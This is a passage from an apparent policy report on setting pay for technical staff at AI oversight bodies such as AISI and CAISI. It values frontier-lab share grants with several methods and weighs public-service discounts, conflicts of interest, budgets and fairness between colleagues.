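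An unlisted company can have several estimates of its share price at once. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 for an Anthropic share in March 2025. The accounts valued RSUs at $5.39 that June, yet options granted to Amodei the same month let him buy shares at $2.38. Companies normally set the exercise price at the board's estimate of what a share is worth, and Anthropic's policy rules out discounted options. Probably the board's estimate was $2.38 at the time and the company later used a higher one for its accounts. At $2.38, the engineer's RSUs would be worth $44,000 a year instead of $100,000.

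Investors' prices are usually a little too high for valuing staff shares, because investors often buy shares with extra rights, such as being repaid before ordinary shareholders. The value in the company's accounts is probably the best choice, since auditors check it and it applies to staff shares. Whatever the choice, the survey must use the same kind of price for every employer.

### Options and the Black–Scholes formula

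An option is harder to value than an RSU because it pays only if the share price rises above the exercise price. Companies commonly use a formula that the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] ÷ (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

- C is the value of the option today.
- S is the share price today.
- K is the exercise price, which the holder pays for the share.
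- T is the time in years until the holder uses the option or it expires.
- r is the yearly interest rate on a safe investment, such as a government bond.
- σ (sigma) is volatility, a measure of how much the share price swings in a year.
- N(d) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below d.
- ln is the natural logarithm and e is its base, about 2.718.

The first term is today's value of the share the holder may receive. The second is today's value of the price the holder may pay. Both allow for the chance that the share never rises above K and the holder lets the option lapse. This form of the formula applies to shares that pay no dividends.

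Amodei's 992,500 options had a reported value of $4.03 million, or $4.06 each. The formula gives the same value per option for a share price of $5.39 and an exercise price of $2.38 if we assume, for illustration, a life of five years, an interest rate of 4 per cent and a volatility of 67 per cent. With these inputs, d₁ is 1.43 and d₂ is −0.07, so the first term is $4.98, the second is $0.92, and the difference is $4.06.

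With a share price of $2.38 and the other inputs unchanged, the option is worth only $1.41. Volatility matters less in this case, since raising it from 40 to 100 per cent increases the value from $3.62 to $4.59.

Black and Scholes derived the formula by showing that a trader could copy the option's payoff by constantly buying and selling the share with borrowed money. If that is possible, the option must cost the same as the copy, however cautious its holder is. This reasoning fits an unlisted company badly:

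- Nobody can trade the shares constantly, and outsiders see a price only when the company raises money or buys shares back.
- The volatility has to come from listed companies that may be quite different.
- The formula treats price changes as smooth, while Anthropic's investors paid $14.10 a share in September 2025 and $25.91 in February 2026.
- Employees usually can't sell their options, and they lose the unvested ones if they leave.

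Accountants partly solve the last problem by setting T to the time staff are likely to hold the options, which is shorter than the options' legal term. This still doesn't account for employees who have most of their wealth in one company.

### What a cautious employee would accept in cash

Shares in a start-up are worth less to an employee with most of his or her savings in the company than to a fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies, because the employee would be hurt more if the start-up failed. The economists Brian Hall and Kevin Murphy applied this idea to executive stock options in the early 2000s. They calculated the certainty equivalent, the amount of guaranteed cash that would make an executive as well off as the options. For executives with much of their wealth in their own company, it was well below the Black–Scholes value, and it was lower still for those who were more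 cautious or less diversified.

The calculation needs the employee's other wealth, W, the possible future values of the shares, V, and a utility function, U, which measures how much satisfaction a given amount of wealth brings. The certainty equivalent is the amount X that solves:

U(W + X) = average of U(W + V)

A common choice is U(w) = w^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), where γ (gamma) measures caution. At γ = 2 this simplifies to −1/w.

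As a simplified example, suppose a $400,000 grant has a one-in-four chance of becoming worth $1.6 million and otherwise becomes worthless. Its average value is still $400,000. An engineer with $400,000 in savings would end up with either $2 million or $400,000. With wealth measured in millions of dollars, the average utility at γ = 2 is −(¼ ÷ 2 + ¾ ÷ 0.4) = −2, the same as for guaranteed wealth of $500,000. The grant is therefore worth $100,000 in cash to the engineer, or $25,000 for each of the four years.

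The result depends heavily on the engineer's caution and savings. A less cautious engineer (γ = 1, where utility becomes the logarithm of wealth) would accept $198,000, and a more cautious one (γ = 3) $59,000. With $4 million in savings and γ = 2, the figure rises to $308,000.

This method suits a public body, which can offer only cash and needs to know how much would compete with a share grant. Encouragingly, the government may need to spend less than the lab does. But a pay scale can't depend on each applicant's savings and tolerance for risk. Lab staff may also be more optimistic about their company than outside investors are, in which case they would want more cash than the shares are worth on paper.

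The deduction should be much smaller for listed companies. An engineer at Google can sell each share soon after it vests and put the money elsewhere. It would be practical to count listed companies' RSUs in full and deduct a fixed percentage from the value of unlisted companies' shares. The percentage would be a judgement, but the public body could publish it and apply it to every unlisted employer.

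### What past grants turned out to be worth

The remaining method multiplies the shares from an old grant by what they fetched later. Applied to the engineer's 18,500 RSUs a year, it gives:

| Date | Price per share | Yearly value of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, grant | $5.39 | $100,000 |
| End of 2025, company valuation | $17.66 | $327,000 |
| April 2026, company buyback | $25.91 | $480,000 |
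| November 2026, listing price | $83.00 | $1.54 million |

The buyback price comes from International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which reports that Anthropic bought about 180 million shares for $4.66 billion. The $480,000 was a paper value because the engineer could not have sold any of these RSUs in that buyback, since none could vest before the listing.

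The share price kept moving even after the listing. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), so the grant's value fell from $2.07 million to $1.80 million a year that day. The research firm PitchBook had estimated $79 a share. SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day and about $1.95 trillion by November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

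How much staff receive for their shares also depends on when they sell. In 2025 Anthropic let staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20 per cent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The price was the same as in the March funding round, or $5.61 a share adjusted for the split. Someone who sold the full $2 million of shares would have had nearly $30 million at the listing price by keeping them.

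The joining date matters even more. An engineer who received $400,000 of RSUs in the summer of 2026, at about $64 each, would have got 6,300. At the listing price they are worth about $130,000 a year, compared with $1.54 million for the colleague who joined a year earlier. The head of Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, told Reuters that junior staff who joined early should do better than senior staff who joined just before the listing. Using realised gains as a benchmark would therefore make public servants' pay depend on when lab staff joined, which is unrelated to the work.

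Survivorship bias makes the method worse. Imagine ten AI start-ups that each grant an engineer $400,000 in shares. Nine fail and the tenth does as well as Anthropic. A later survey would include only the tenth, whose engineer earned $1.54 million a year from the shares. The other nine engineers earned nothing from theirs, so the average across all ten was $154,000 a year and the median was zero. The failed companies no longer exist to answer the survey, and their former staff are counted under their new employers. An oversight body that uses today's frontier labs as comparators is choosing companies that have already succeeded. Grant-date value is much less biased, because the companies estimated it before anyone knew which of them would succeed.

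### Comparing the results

This is how each method changes the benchmark for the engineer on $350,000. The certainty equivalent comes from the invented gamble, with γ = 2 and $400,000 in savings.

| Method | Shares counted per year | Benchmark | Public pay at a 40% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shares out | $0 | $350,000 | $210,000 |
| Certainty equivalent | $25,000 | $375,000 | $225,000 |
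| Grant-date value | $100,000 | $450,000 | $270,000 |
| Value at listing price | $1.54 million | $1.89 million | $1.13 million |

Rejecting realised gains is the most important decision, because the other three methods differ by at most $60,000 in public pay for a grant of this size. That difference grows with the grant. At Anthropic's average grant of $274,000 a year, counting grant-date value would put public pay at $374,000.

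Grant-date value with a fixed deduction for unlisted companies seems the best of these. It counts the shares that labs use to compete for staff, relies on figures that companies already produce, and doesn't raise public servants' pay when share prices rise after the grant. It can still rise sharply if labs respond to higher share prices with bigger grants, so the public body would need to smooth it over several years. Such grants can be large, with OpenAI's stock pay projected to average $1.5 million per employee for 2025.

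### The shares that a recruit gives up

The benchmark measures what a lab would pay someone to start now. Someone who already works at a lab would also forfeit unvested shares by leaving. If the engineer with the June 2025 grant left after eighteen months, they would forfeit about 46,400 of the 74,200 RSUs. At $83 each, those are worth $3.85 million, or almost twenty years' pay at the top of the AI Security Institute's scale.

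Anthropic's option holders had $119 billion in paper gains on 30 September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to The Business Times. The other $46 billion depends on people staying, and averages $8.7 million per employee before counting any RSUs, though a few very large holdings pull the average up. According to the prospectus, Rao's protection for his unvested equity was worth $134 million at the end of 2025.

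These losses don't belong in the benchmark because they reflect how much the share price has risen since each person joined. The two engineers do the same job and received grants of the same size, but the one who joined in the summer of 2026 would forfeit about $520,000 by leaving soon afterwards, while the one who joined in June 2025 would forfeit $3.85 million.

Private employers often give an important recruit a one-off award to replace what they forfeit by changing jobs. A government could keep a small fund for this, but at these prices it would cover few recruits. Replacing one engineer's $3.85 million would cost about a sixth as much as paying all of AISI's roughly 100 staff the top rate for a year, including pensions.

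Recruiting people with less to lose would be cheaper, such as employees whose grants have nearly finished vesting, recent joiners, and university researchers. Labs can make the first group harder to recruit by granting new shares before the old ones have vested. Recruiters for a public body would therefore do well to ask candidates about their vesting dates and offer flexible start dates, because waiting three months for a candidate's next batch of shares to vest costs the body very little.

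### Are people easier to recruit after they cash out?

Large gains may lead some people into public service. Someone who has sold $5 million of shares can move from $450,000 a year to $195,000 without much hardship. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former Anthropic employees could hold at least $1 million in vested equity before tax, The Business Times reports. If 1% of them took jobs at an oversight body, that would be 28 people, more than a quarter of AISI's staff. Both this estimate and Hill's figure of 598 people with at least $100 million come from models, since the prospectus doesn't show who owns what.

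Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's staff care about more than their own wealth. The company matches shares that employees donate to charity, and it booked a $2 billion expense in the third quarter of 2026 for matching gifts made in August, according to Protos. People who give away shares on that scale might also accept a lower salary for work they think is important. But donations can bring tax relief and don't require anyone to change jobs, so this is weak evidence about recruitment. The AISI staff who gave up multimillion-dollar packages for a "tour of duty" are a more relevant example, although they are a small group.

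On the other hand, the rise in the share price increased the value of unvested shares as well as vested ones. Rich employees can also retire, invest or start companies instead of taking a government post. Any guess I made would be hard to defend, so it would be more useful to count how many people who sold shares in the 2025 and 2026 buybacks later joined public bodies.

Many of the new millionaires can't yet spend the money. Eligible Anthropic staff could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading and may sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes its 2026 results, according to International Business Times UK. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that after that, most employees will have to use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The law requires at least 30 days between making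 such a plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many employees. If cashing out makes people easier to recruit, the effect is more likely to appear during 2027 than straight after the listing.

### What a public body can offer in place of shares

Vesting gives lab staff a reason to stay, and a public body can do the same with cash.

Deferred cash is the closest substitute for shares. The employer might promise £40,000 for each year of service and pay the whole £160,000 at the end of the fourth year, or pay each year's £40,000 one year late. Staff know the amount from the start, so cautious employees have no reason to discount it for risk as they would start-up shares. However, it won't attract people who want a chance at a fortune. Inflation also reduces the value of a fixed sum, and staff may doubt that a future government will keep the promise unless it is in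 their contracts.

Civil service pensions are already a kind of deferred pay, but they do less than shares and options to keep people in the job, because staff who leave normally keep the pension they have built up. A 30-year-old researcher may also give little thought to an income that starts decades later.

Retention payments go to staff who stay until a set date, such as the end of a major testing programme. Some of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway. If an institute pays £30,000 to each of 100 employees and persuades ten to stay who would otherwise have left, it has spent £3 million, or £300,000 for each person it persuaded. Limiting the payments to jobs with high turnover would cut the waste, though colleagues who get nothing may resent it.

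Fixed terms instead reduce what the recruit gives up. A researcher who joins for two years can treat the lower pay as temporary and return to industry afterwards. The public body gets recent knowledge of how the labs work, but it has to recruit again every two years and loses people just as they know the job well. Staff who expect to return to a lab may also hesitate to annoy it. A payment for completing the term would at least discourage people from leaving early.

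All these payments count towards any legal limit on total pay, so the American cap on salary and bonuses leaves little room for them at the top of the pay scale.

A government could also mimic shares more directly, with a bonus that rises and falls with an index of AI companies' share prices. That would be a serious mistake for an oversight body, since its inspectors would gain whenever the companies they inspect did well. A bonus linked to the whole stock market would avoid most of that conflict, but it would make pay riskier, which cautious staff dislike, and would give them no reason to test models better.

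### Making recruits sell their shares

Recruits from the labs have the same conflict of interest if they keep their old shares. After eighteen months, the engineer with the June 2025 grant would own about 27,800 vested shares. A test result that cut an $83 share price by 10 per cent would cost that engineer about $231,000, more than a year's pay at the top of AISI's scale. Even an honest tester would have trouble persuading the public or a rival lab that the shares made no difference.

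American law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in official matters that directly affect their own finances, unless an exemption or waiver applies. British civil servants must declare shareholdings that bear on their work and follow their department's instructions to keep, sell or manage them. For staff who test models or decide on enforcement, a public body has little choice but to require a sale. An official could in principle keep the shares and stay out of any work on that company, but there are only a handful of frontier labs to oversee, so a tester barred from working on one would miss a large part of the job and find it harder to compare labs.

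The rule also has to cover shares in companies that own stakes in the labs. Amazon invested in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, according to Forge Global, and Nvidia has stakes in Anthropic and dozens of other AI companies, according to Gulf News. Someone who sells Anthropic shares and buys Amazon's still has a diluted interest in Anthropic. Broad index funds are the usual compromise, but the largest technology companies now make up a good part of those too.

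Recruits may be unable to sell their shares at once. Anthropic's restrictions cover former employees as well as current ones, so resigning does not free the shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier. A recruit who left Anthropic in December 2026 might therefore have to avoid work on the company until about May 2027. Staff at an unlisted lab such as OpenAI may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, which gives the company some control over when a former employee can start full duties at the regulator.

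A public body can plan for this by agreeing a timetable with the recruit before he or she starts. The recruit would declare every holding, work only on other companies at first, and sell each batch of shares as soon as the restrictions allow. Preset trading plans suit this well because the recruit fixes the sales in advance and can't time them using what he or she learns at work.

The US government can let officials who have to sell their shares postpone capital gains tax if they put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds. Henry Paulson sold his Goldman Sachs shares under this provision when he became Treasury Secretary in 2006. At a federal rate of 20 per cent, an early lab employee with a $10 million gain could postpone $2 million of tax, about ten years of salary at the General Schedule ceiling. The provision applies only to gains on shares the person already owns,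 so it doesn't make up for unvested shares they lose by leaving the company.

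## Setting the public-service discount and working out the pay scale

After choosing its comparators and valuing their shares, a government still has to decide how far below the market to pay. The moral reason for paying less is that public servants should give something up, because taxpayers fund them and they ought to want the job for its own sake. The practical reason is that the job offers things people accept in place of cash, such as a good pension, security, a sense of purpose and better prospects afterwards.

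### The moral discount

The best-known moral discount is Singapore's, which sets the benchmark for ministers' pay at 40 per cent below the median income of the 1,000 highest-earning citizens. A 2026 review raised this benchmark from S$1.1 million to S$1.8 million a year. In *Speech by Minister Chan Chun Sing for Motion on Government’s response*, however, Chan (2026) expected most ministers to earn only about S$1.35 million by the end of the parliamentary term, roughly 55 per cent below the median before the discount.

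The moral argument gives no reason to set the discount at 40 per cent rather than 20 or 60. A discount made on moral grounds also has to come on top of any practical discount. If the pension, security and purpose of a public job are worth 30 per cent of the benchmark to a researcher, a 30 per cent discount leaves the researcher no worse off, so there is no sacrifice. A sacrifice requires a larger discount, which makes the lab's offer better for the researcher.

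A large discount can select for the people who value the work most, which supporters may welcome, but it also attracts people who have no lab offer and people rich enough not to care about the salary. An engineer with children and a London mortgage may be just as committed as a colleague who has already sold several million dollars of shares, but the colleague can afford the discount much more easily. Experiments on pay and motivation can test how well low pay selects for commitment. An oversight body that is short of candidates has more use for the practical discount, which it can at least try to measure.

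### Pricing the benefits

The practical discount is the one that makes the public job and the lab job equally attractive:

practical discount = (value of the benefits − value of the burdens) ÷ benchmark

Everything is in money per year and relative to what the lab offers, so a benefit that the lab also provides doesn't count.

The pension is the easiest benefit to price. AISI's department contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary, or about £21,600 a year at the top of the technical scale. That is less than 6 per cent of a $500,000 benchmark, which is about £373,000 at $1.34 to the pound, the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

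The labs provide pensions too. OpenAI's British arm spent £2.8 million on pensions and other benefits in 2025, or about £25,000 for each of its 110 staff. Although the figure covers more than pensions, it leaves little reason to think that AISI's pension justifies a discount of more than a few percentage points.

Staff may value the pension at more or less than the department pays for it. The civil service scheme promises an income for life that rises with inflation, which is expensive to buy privately. In the main scheme, each year of work adds 2.32 per cent of that year's pensionable pay to the yearly pension, so a year at Level 7 adds about £1,730 a year from state pension age. A 55-year-old might value that more highly than a 25-year-old, who has to wait more than forty years for it.

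Candidates also need to know how large the contribution is, and the AI Security Institute's adverts have been inconsistent. The benefits paragraph in its *Research Scientist, AISI* advert gives a contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97 per cent of the full salary, including the allowance. Its September 2026 advert applies the percentage to base salary only, which would make the contribution for the same job £12,311. A candidate who relied on the larger figure would overvalue the job by about £12,300 a year.

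Putting a value on job security takes some guesswork. Suppose a lab engineer is six percentage points more likely than a civil servant to lose their job in any year, and would need six months to find another. At a salary of $500,000, the extra risk costs the engineer an average of $15,000 a year, or 3 per cent of the benchmark. The cost is probably lower while AI engineers are in such demand.

A government job is also not always more secure than a private one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI. The Associated Press reports that his successor resigned after a few months. Directors are more exposed to politics than evaluators, but a candidate could reasonably wonder whether CAISI's work will continue in its present form.

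Public service can also raise later pay. If three years of testing every lab's models adds $20,000 a year to an engineer's salary for the following six years, the engineer earns an extra $120,000, or $40,000 for each year of service. But the employer most likely to pay the higher salary is a lab. An oversight body that counts on this benefit is relying on the companies it oversees to make up for its lower pay, and its staff have a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

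Purpose is probably worth more than any of these. The New York Times reported that Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, joined AISI instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. AISI also offers its researchers early access to several frontier models, opportunities to publish, and freedom from product deadlines.

How large a pay cut someone will accept for a sense of purpose depends on what other job they could take. A candidate who could otherwise work at an advertising company may give up a lot of money to work on AI safety at AISI. But if the alternative is Anthropic's alignment team, the candidate may think the two jobs equally worthwhile, and then purpose justifies no discount. This is a problem for an oversight body because the people with the most relevant experience often have that kind of alternative.

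### Subtracting the burdens

Security vetting mainly reduces the number of candidates. The AI Security Institute (AISI) strongly prefers candidates eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and some jobs need a higher clearance. AISI says the two lower levels usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Candidates who pass easily need no extra pay for being vetted. But when a body has to turn away strong foreign candidates, losing the remaining ones over pay does more harm.

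Having to sell lab shares is a burden for recruits who expect the price to rise, but a more cautious recruit might have sold them anyway.

Limits on later jobs can cost much more. The British civil service can make departing staff wait before taking a job that conflicts with their old one. American law is narrower for most technical staff, since it mainly stops former officials from representing a company to the government on matters they handled. A strict AI regulator might want to go further and bar its testers from joining any lab for six months.

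A tester who expects $500,000 a year at a lab but has to spend the six-month waiting period in a job that pays $200,000 a year loses $150,000. Spread over three years of service, that is $50,000 a year, or 10 per cent of the benchmark. The regulator could make up the difference, at a cost of $150,000.

The work can also be stressful. Several AISI employees went on sick leave because of stress, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The report attributes the stress to tight schedules for testing unreleased models and fears about how fast the technology is advancing. Lab staff made similar complaints in the same report, so stress should reduce the discount only if it is worse at the oversight body.

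The table adds up these items for an engineer with a $500,000 benchmark. The figures for security, later pay and the waiting period come from the examples above, and the other two are guesses.

| Item | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Pension, beyond what the lab provides | +$15,000 |
| Lower risk of losing the job | +$15,000 |
| Higher pay later | +$40,000 |
| Six-month wait before joining a lab | −$50,000 |
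| Vetting and forced share sales | −$15,000 |
| **Total without purpose** | **+$5,000** |

These items justify a discount of only 1 per cent. To accept a 40 per cent discount, or $200,000, the engineer would have to value the purpose of the work at $195,000 a year. Some people evidently do, but the example suggests governments should be wary of using the pension to justify a large discount.

### Learning from job offers

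The oversight body has to infer how much pay candidates will give up for a sense of purpose from their decisions on job offers, since nobody can look that figure up. For each offer, it would record the pay, the candidate's best alternative and whether the candidate accepted.

Suppose the body makes twenty offers at each of three discounts, and eighteen candidates accept at 20 per cent, fifteen at 40 per cent and eight at 60 per cent. If the body needs two-thirds of its offers to be accepted, it can set the discount at about 45 per cent, based on a straight line between the last two results. If it has plenty of good applicants and needs only two in five offers to be accepted, it can set the discount at 60 per cent.

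Real data would be harder to interpret because the strongest candidates tend to get both the highest public offers and the best lab offers, so they may decline more often despite the higher pay. A simple comparison could then make higher pay appear to put people off. The body can reduce this problem by comparing candidates whom interviewers rated equally before anyone discussed salary.

It could also vary the pay at random within a grade. AISI's scale allows a range of £10,000 at most levels, but that is less than 3 per cent of a £373,000 benchmark and would probably change few decisions. A body would also need about 350 offers at each pay level to reliably detect a rise in acceptances from 60 to 70 per cent, and AISI has only about 100 staff. It would learn more from a large change to the whole scale, though other things might change at the same time.

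Offer data also leave out everyone who saw the salary in the advert and didn't apply. If half the suitable people at the labs rule out AISI because of its published maximum, the acceptance rate among the rest could still be high. It would help to survey people who considered applying and to ask departing staff what they will earn in their next job. Until it has such data, a body can look at the discounts that staff at similar employers already accept.

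### The discounts in force today

The tops of the base pay ranges that Gardhouse and colleagues collected give a rough measure of these discounts. The table compares each one with $422,000, the top of the ordinary range at the labs' European offices. The last column adds the notional share grant to the labs' pay, at its grant-date value of $100,000 a year.

| Employer | Top base pay | Discount on base pay | Discount with shares included |
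|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $109,000 | 74% | 79% |
| AISI, in the study | $175,000 | 59% | 66% |
| AISI, Level 7 in 2026 | $194,000 (£145,000) | 54% | 63% |
| METR | $340,000 | 19% | 35% |

The figure for METR is an imperfect estimate of how much pay people will give up for a sense of purpose. It is useful because METR's staff do similar work to AISI's and have no civil service pension. But it reflects what METR chose to pay, and METR might have filled its posts for less. METR also competes with Californian pay, so its true discount may be larger than 19 per cent.

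AISI's figure shows that some good people accept a discount of more than 60 per cent, but the body may also need people who would not accept one that large.

The evidence is consistent with any discount between about 35 and 65 per cent once shares are included. A new body could reasonably start at 40 per cent, nearer to METR's discount than to AISI's, and adjust it as offers come in. A discount that is too small is harder to correct than one that is too large, because a government can raise pay much more easily than it can cut it.

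### From the benchmark to a salary

Take a senior engineer at a lab with base pay of $400,000. With the notional share grant, the benchmark is $500,000 at grant-date value and $1.94 million at Anthropic's listing price. Three discounts then give these salaries:

| Discount | Benchmark of $500,000 | Benchmark of $1.94 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $400,000 | $1.55 million |
| 40% | $300,000 | $1.16 million |
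| 60% | $200,000 | $776,000 |

The lowest salary in the table, $200,000, comes from applying a 60 per cent discount to the $500,000 benchmark. A government that set pay this way would barely raise its current maximum, since AISI's is about $194,000 and the American General Schedule stops at $197,200.

No ordinary discount makes the listing-price benchmark affordable. Cutting $1.94 million to $300,000 would take a discount of about 85 per cent, which would be wrong as soon as the share price changed.

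A complete scale needs a benchmark for each grade. The next table uses an invented scale for 100 technical staff to compare a single 40 per cent discount with one that grows with seniority.

| Grade | Staff | Benchmark | Pay at a 40% discount | Graduated discount | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 30 | $250,000 | $150,000 | 30% | $175,000 |
| Experienced | 40 | $350,000 | $210,000 | 35% | $227,500 |
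| Senior | 20 | $500,000 | $300,000 | 40% | $300,000 |
| Principal | 10 | $800,000 | $480,000 | 55% | $360,000 |

Both versions cost about $24 million a year. The graduated discount lowers the pay of each of the ten principals by $120,000, which covers almost all of the increase for the seventy people in the two lower grades.

### Should senior staff take a larger discount?

Senior people can probably accept a larger discount because they have usually had longer to save. A principal researcher who has sold lab shares can live comfortably on $360,000, while a junior one may be paying off student debt. Senior staff also have more influence over what the body does, so they may find the job more meaningful. The AISI recruits who gave up multimillion-dollar packages are some evidence that experienced people will accept very large discounts. A minister would also find a salary of $480,000 harder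 to defend than one of $360,000, even if the discount is the same.

On the other hand, senior staff are the hardest to replace. A body can train a junior evaluator in a year or two, but few people have led safety testing at a frontier lab. The graduated discount also makes promotion less attractive. A senior engineer who becomes a principal gains $60,000 under the graduated discount and $180,000 under the single one, while the same promotion at a lab is worth $300,000. Staff who are ready for promotion may seek it at a lab instead.

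AISI's discount is already larger for its better-paid technical staff. In Gardhouse and colleagues' data on senior technical jobs, the bottom of AISI's pay range is 48 per cent below the bottom of the labs' range, and the top is 59 per cent below the top. METR's discount hardly changes, from 17 per cent at the bottom to 19 per cent at the top, and the EU AI Office's falls slightly, from 78 to 74 per cent. AISI's larger discount at the top may simply result from a ceiling on its allowance, since its adverts don't explain it as a policy.

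A single discount makes sense as the starting point because it is easier to explain and harder to manipulate. The body could then increase the discount for the top grades if candidates for those grades accept offers more often than junior candidates do. If principals are the ones declining, a discount that rises with grade would lower the pay offered to the people the body most needs.

### What 100 technical staff would cost

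Paying 100 technical staff $300,000 each costs $30 million a year. Paying them $1 million each costs $100 million a year, and that salary is below the listing-price benchmark after a 40 per cent discount. The next table compares these payrolls with three budgets.

| Yearly budget | 100 staff at $300,000 | 100 staff at $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, about £66 million ($88 million) | 34% | 113% |
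| CAISI now, $10 million | 300% | 1,000% |
| CAISI under the House draft, $100 million | 30% | 100% |

The figure for AISI's budget comes from Mint and fits the Associated Press's statement that CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which would be nearer $60 million. On that estimate, the $30 million payroll would take half of AISI's budget instead of a third.

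Employers also pay pension and social security contributions. If these add a quarter to salaries, the smaller payroll rises to $37.5 million, or 42 per cent of an $88 million budget. That still leaves AISI about $51 million for its other staff, research grants and computing.

The increase in cost is smaller. Paying 100 technical staff £105,000 each, the start of Level 5 and roughly the middle of AISI's scale, costs about $14 million a year. Raising each salary to $300,000 would cost another $16 million, or about £12 million, a year. The extra £120 million for AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) would cover that increase for ten years, but the government also intends the money for testing, research and technical standards.

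CAISI can't afford the $300,000 salary even at its present size. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI has about thirty. Paying thirty people $300,000 each would take $9 million of CAISI's $10 million in funding.

Congress has considered several larger budgets. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would give CAISI $20 million a year, although he told a House hearing that CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop. He had proposed an amendment for the larger amount and then withdrawn it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a later draft that he introduced with members of both parties, would authorise $300 million over fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and allow some salaries above the usual federal limits, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

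At $20 million a year, CAISI could pay about 50 people $300,000 each and have $5 million left for everything else. At $100 million, it could pay 100 people that much and have $70 million left. But an authorisation only sets a spending limit, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

Within a fixed budget, higher pay means fewer people. If AISI spent half of its $88 million on technical salaries, it could employ 220 people at $200,000, about 147 at $300,000 or 44 at $1 million. A few exceptional researchers might find flaws that a much larger team would miss, but AISI has to test several companies' models, often at short notice, and 44 people can test fewer of them than a larger team could.

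A body that has to rent its own computers also has a smaller share of its budget left for salaries. AISI has priority access to Britain's national supercomputers, while the EU's AI Act doesn't specify how the AI Office will get the computing power it needs, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out.

### Fairness between colleagues

A benchmark based on lab pay could leave engineers earning several times as much as the lawyers and policy officers they work with. The gap is already large at the AI Security Institute, which advertised for a pay and reward lead on a salary of £44,620 and a pension contribution of £12,926. The job includes work on the institute's allowance, but the advertised salary doesn't include one. A Level 4 researcher has only a slightly higher base salary but receives £85,000 to £95,000 with the allowance.

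Raising top technical pay from £145,000 to $300,000 (about £224,000) would take it from just over three times the pay lead's salary to five times.

The objection is partly about effectiveness. A regulator can't act on a test result until its lawyers have turned it into a case that will survive a challenge from the company's lawyers. If the regulator's lawyers leave because they feel undervalued, better testing will achieve less.

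Some evidence suggests that pay gaps affect morale. For *Inequality at Work* (2012), the economists David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez told a random sample of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Those who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied and more likely to look for other work, while those above the median were no happier. But the study compared people in similar jobs. A lawyer may mind less about an engineer's salary than about another lawyer's, so the study gives only limited support to the objection.

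One reply is to apply the same percentage discount to each profession's benchmark. An engineer would still earn more than a lawyer, but both would give up the same proportion of what they could earn elsewhere. That would be fairer than AISI's present pay. At the top of AISI's range, technical staff earn 59 per cent less than the labs pay for similar roles, lawyers 65 per cent less and policy staff 74 per cent less.

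This could even bring colleagues' pay closer together. Top base pay in the labs' European offices is $422,000 for technical staff and about $290,000 for legal and policy staff, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. At AISI, top technical pay is 1.7 times top legal pay and 2.4 times top policy pay. With a 40 per cent discount on the labs' base pay, technical staff would earn up to $253,000 and legal and policy staff up to $174,000.

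Extending the benchmark this way is affordable. Raising fifty policy officers from $74,000 to $174,000 would cost $5 million a year, less than 6 per cent of AISI's budget.

The labs are not the right comparison for most of these staff. If a more suitable comparison put a policy officer's benchmark at $120,000, a 40 per cent discount would give $72,000, about what AISI pays now. The gap with the engineers would then widen as technical pay rose. Equal discounts are fair in that everyone gives up the same share, but they don't guarantee that colleagues will earn similar amounts.

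The EU AI Office, by contrast, has one pay range for technical, legal and policy staff. The top of the range is 62 per cent below what the labs pay lawyers and policy staff and 74 per cent below what they pay technical staff. Technical staff, whom the office finds hardest to recruit, therefore give up a larger share of what they could earn at a lab.

Another reply is that the extra money is for a shortage, so the body should pay it only while the shortage lasts. If the body pays it as an allowance separate from base salary, it can review the amount every few years and reduce it for new recruits if lab pay falls. It can also pay an allowance to lawyers who specialise in AI if the labs start hiring them in large numbers.

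Equal pay law is a further reason for a British employer to tie the allowance to evidence. If most of the technical staff are men and most of the lower-paid staff doing work of equal value are women, the women may have a claim unless the employer can justify the difference. In *Rainey v Greater Glasgow Health Board* (1987), the House of Lords let a health board pay a man it recruited from the private sector more than a woman it hired directly to do the same job, because the board had needed to match private pay to set up its new service.

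In *Enderby v Frenchay Health Authority* (1993), the European Court of Justice held that a shortage of candidates could justify a pay gap, but only the part that the shortage explained. A published benchmark for each job would help an oversight body show how much of a gap comes from the market, and would reveal any part that doesn't.

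## Finding a legal form that allows the pay

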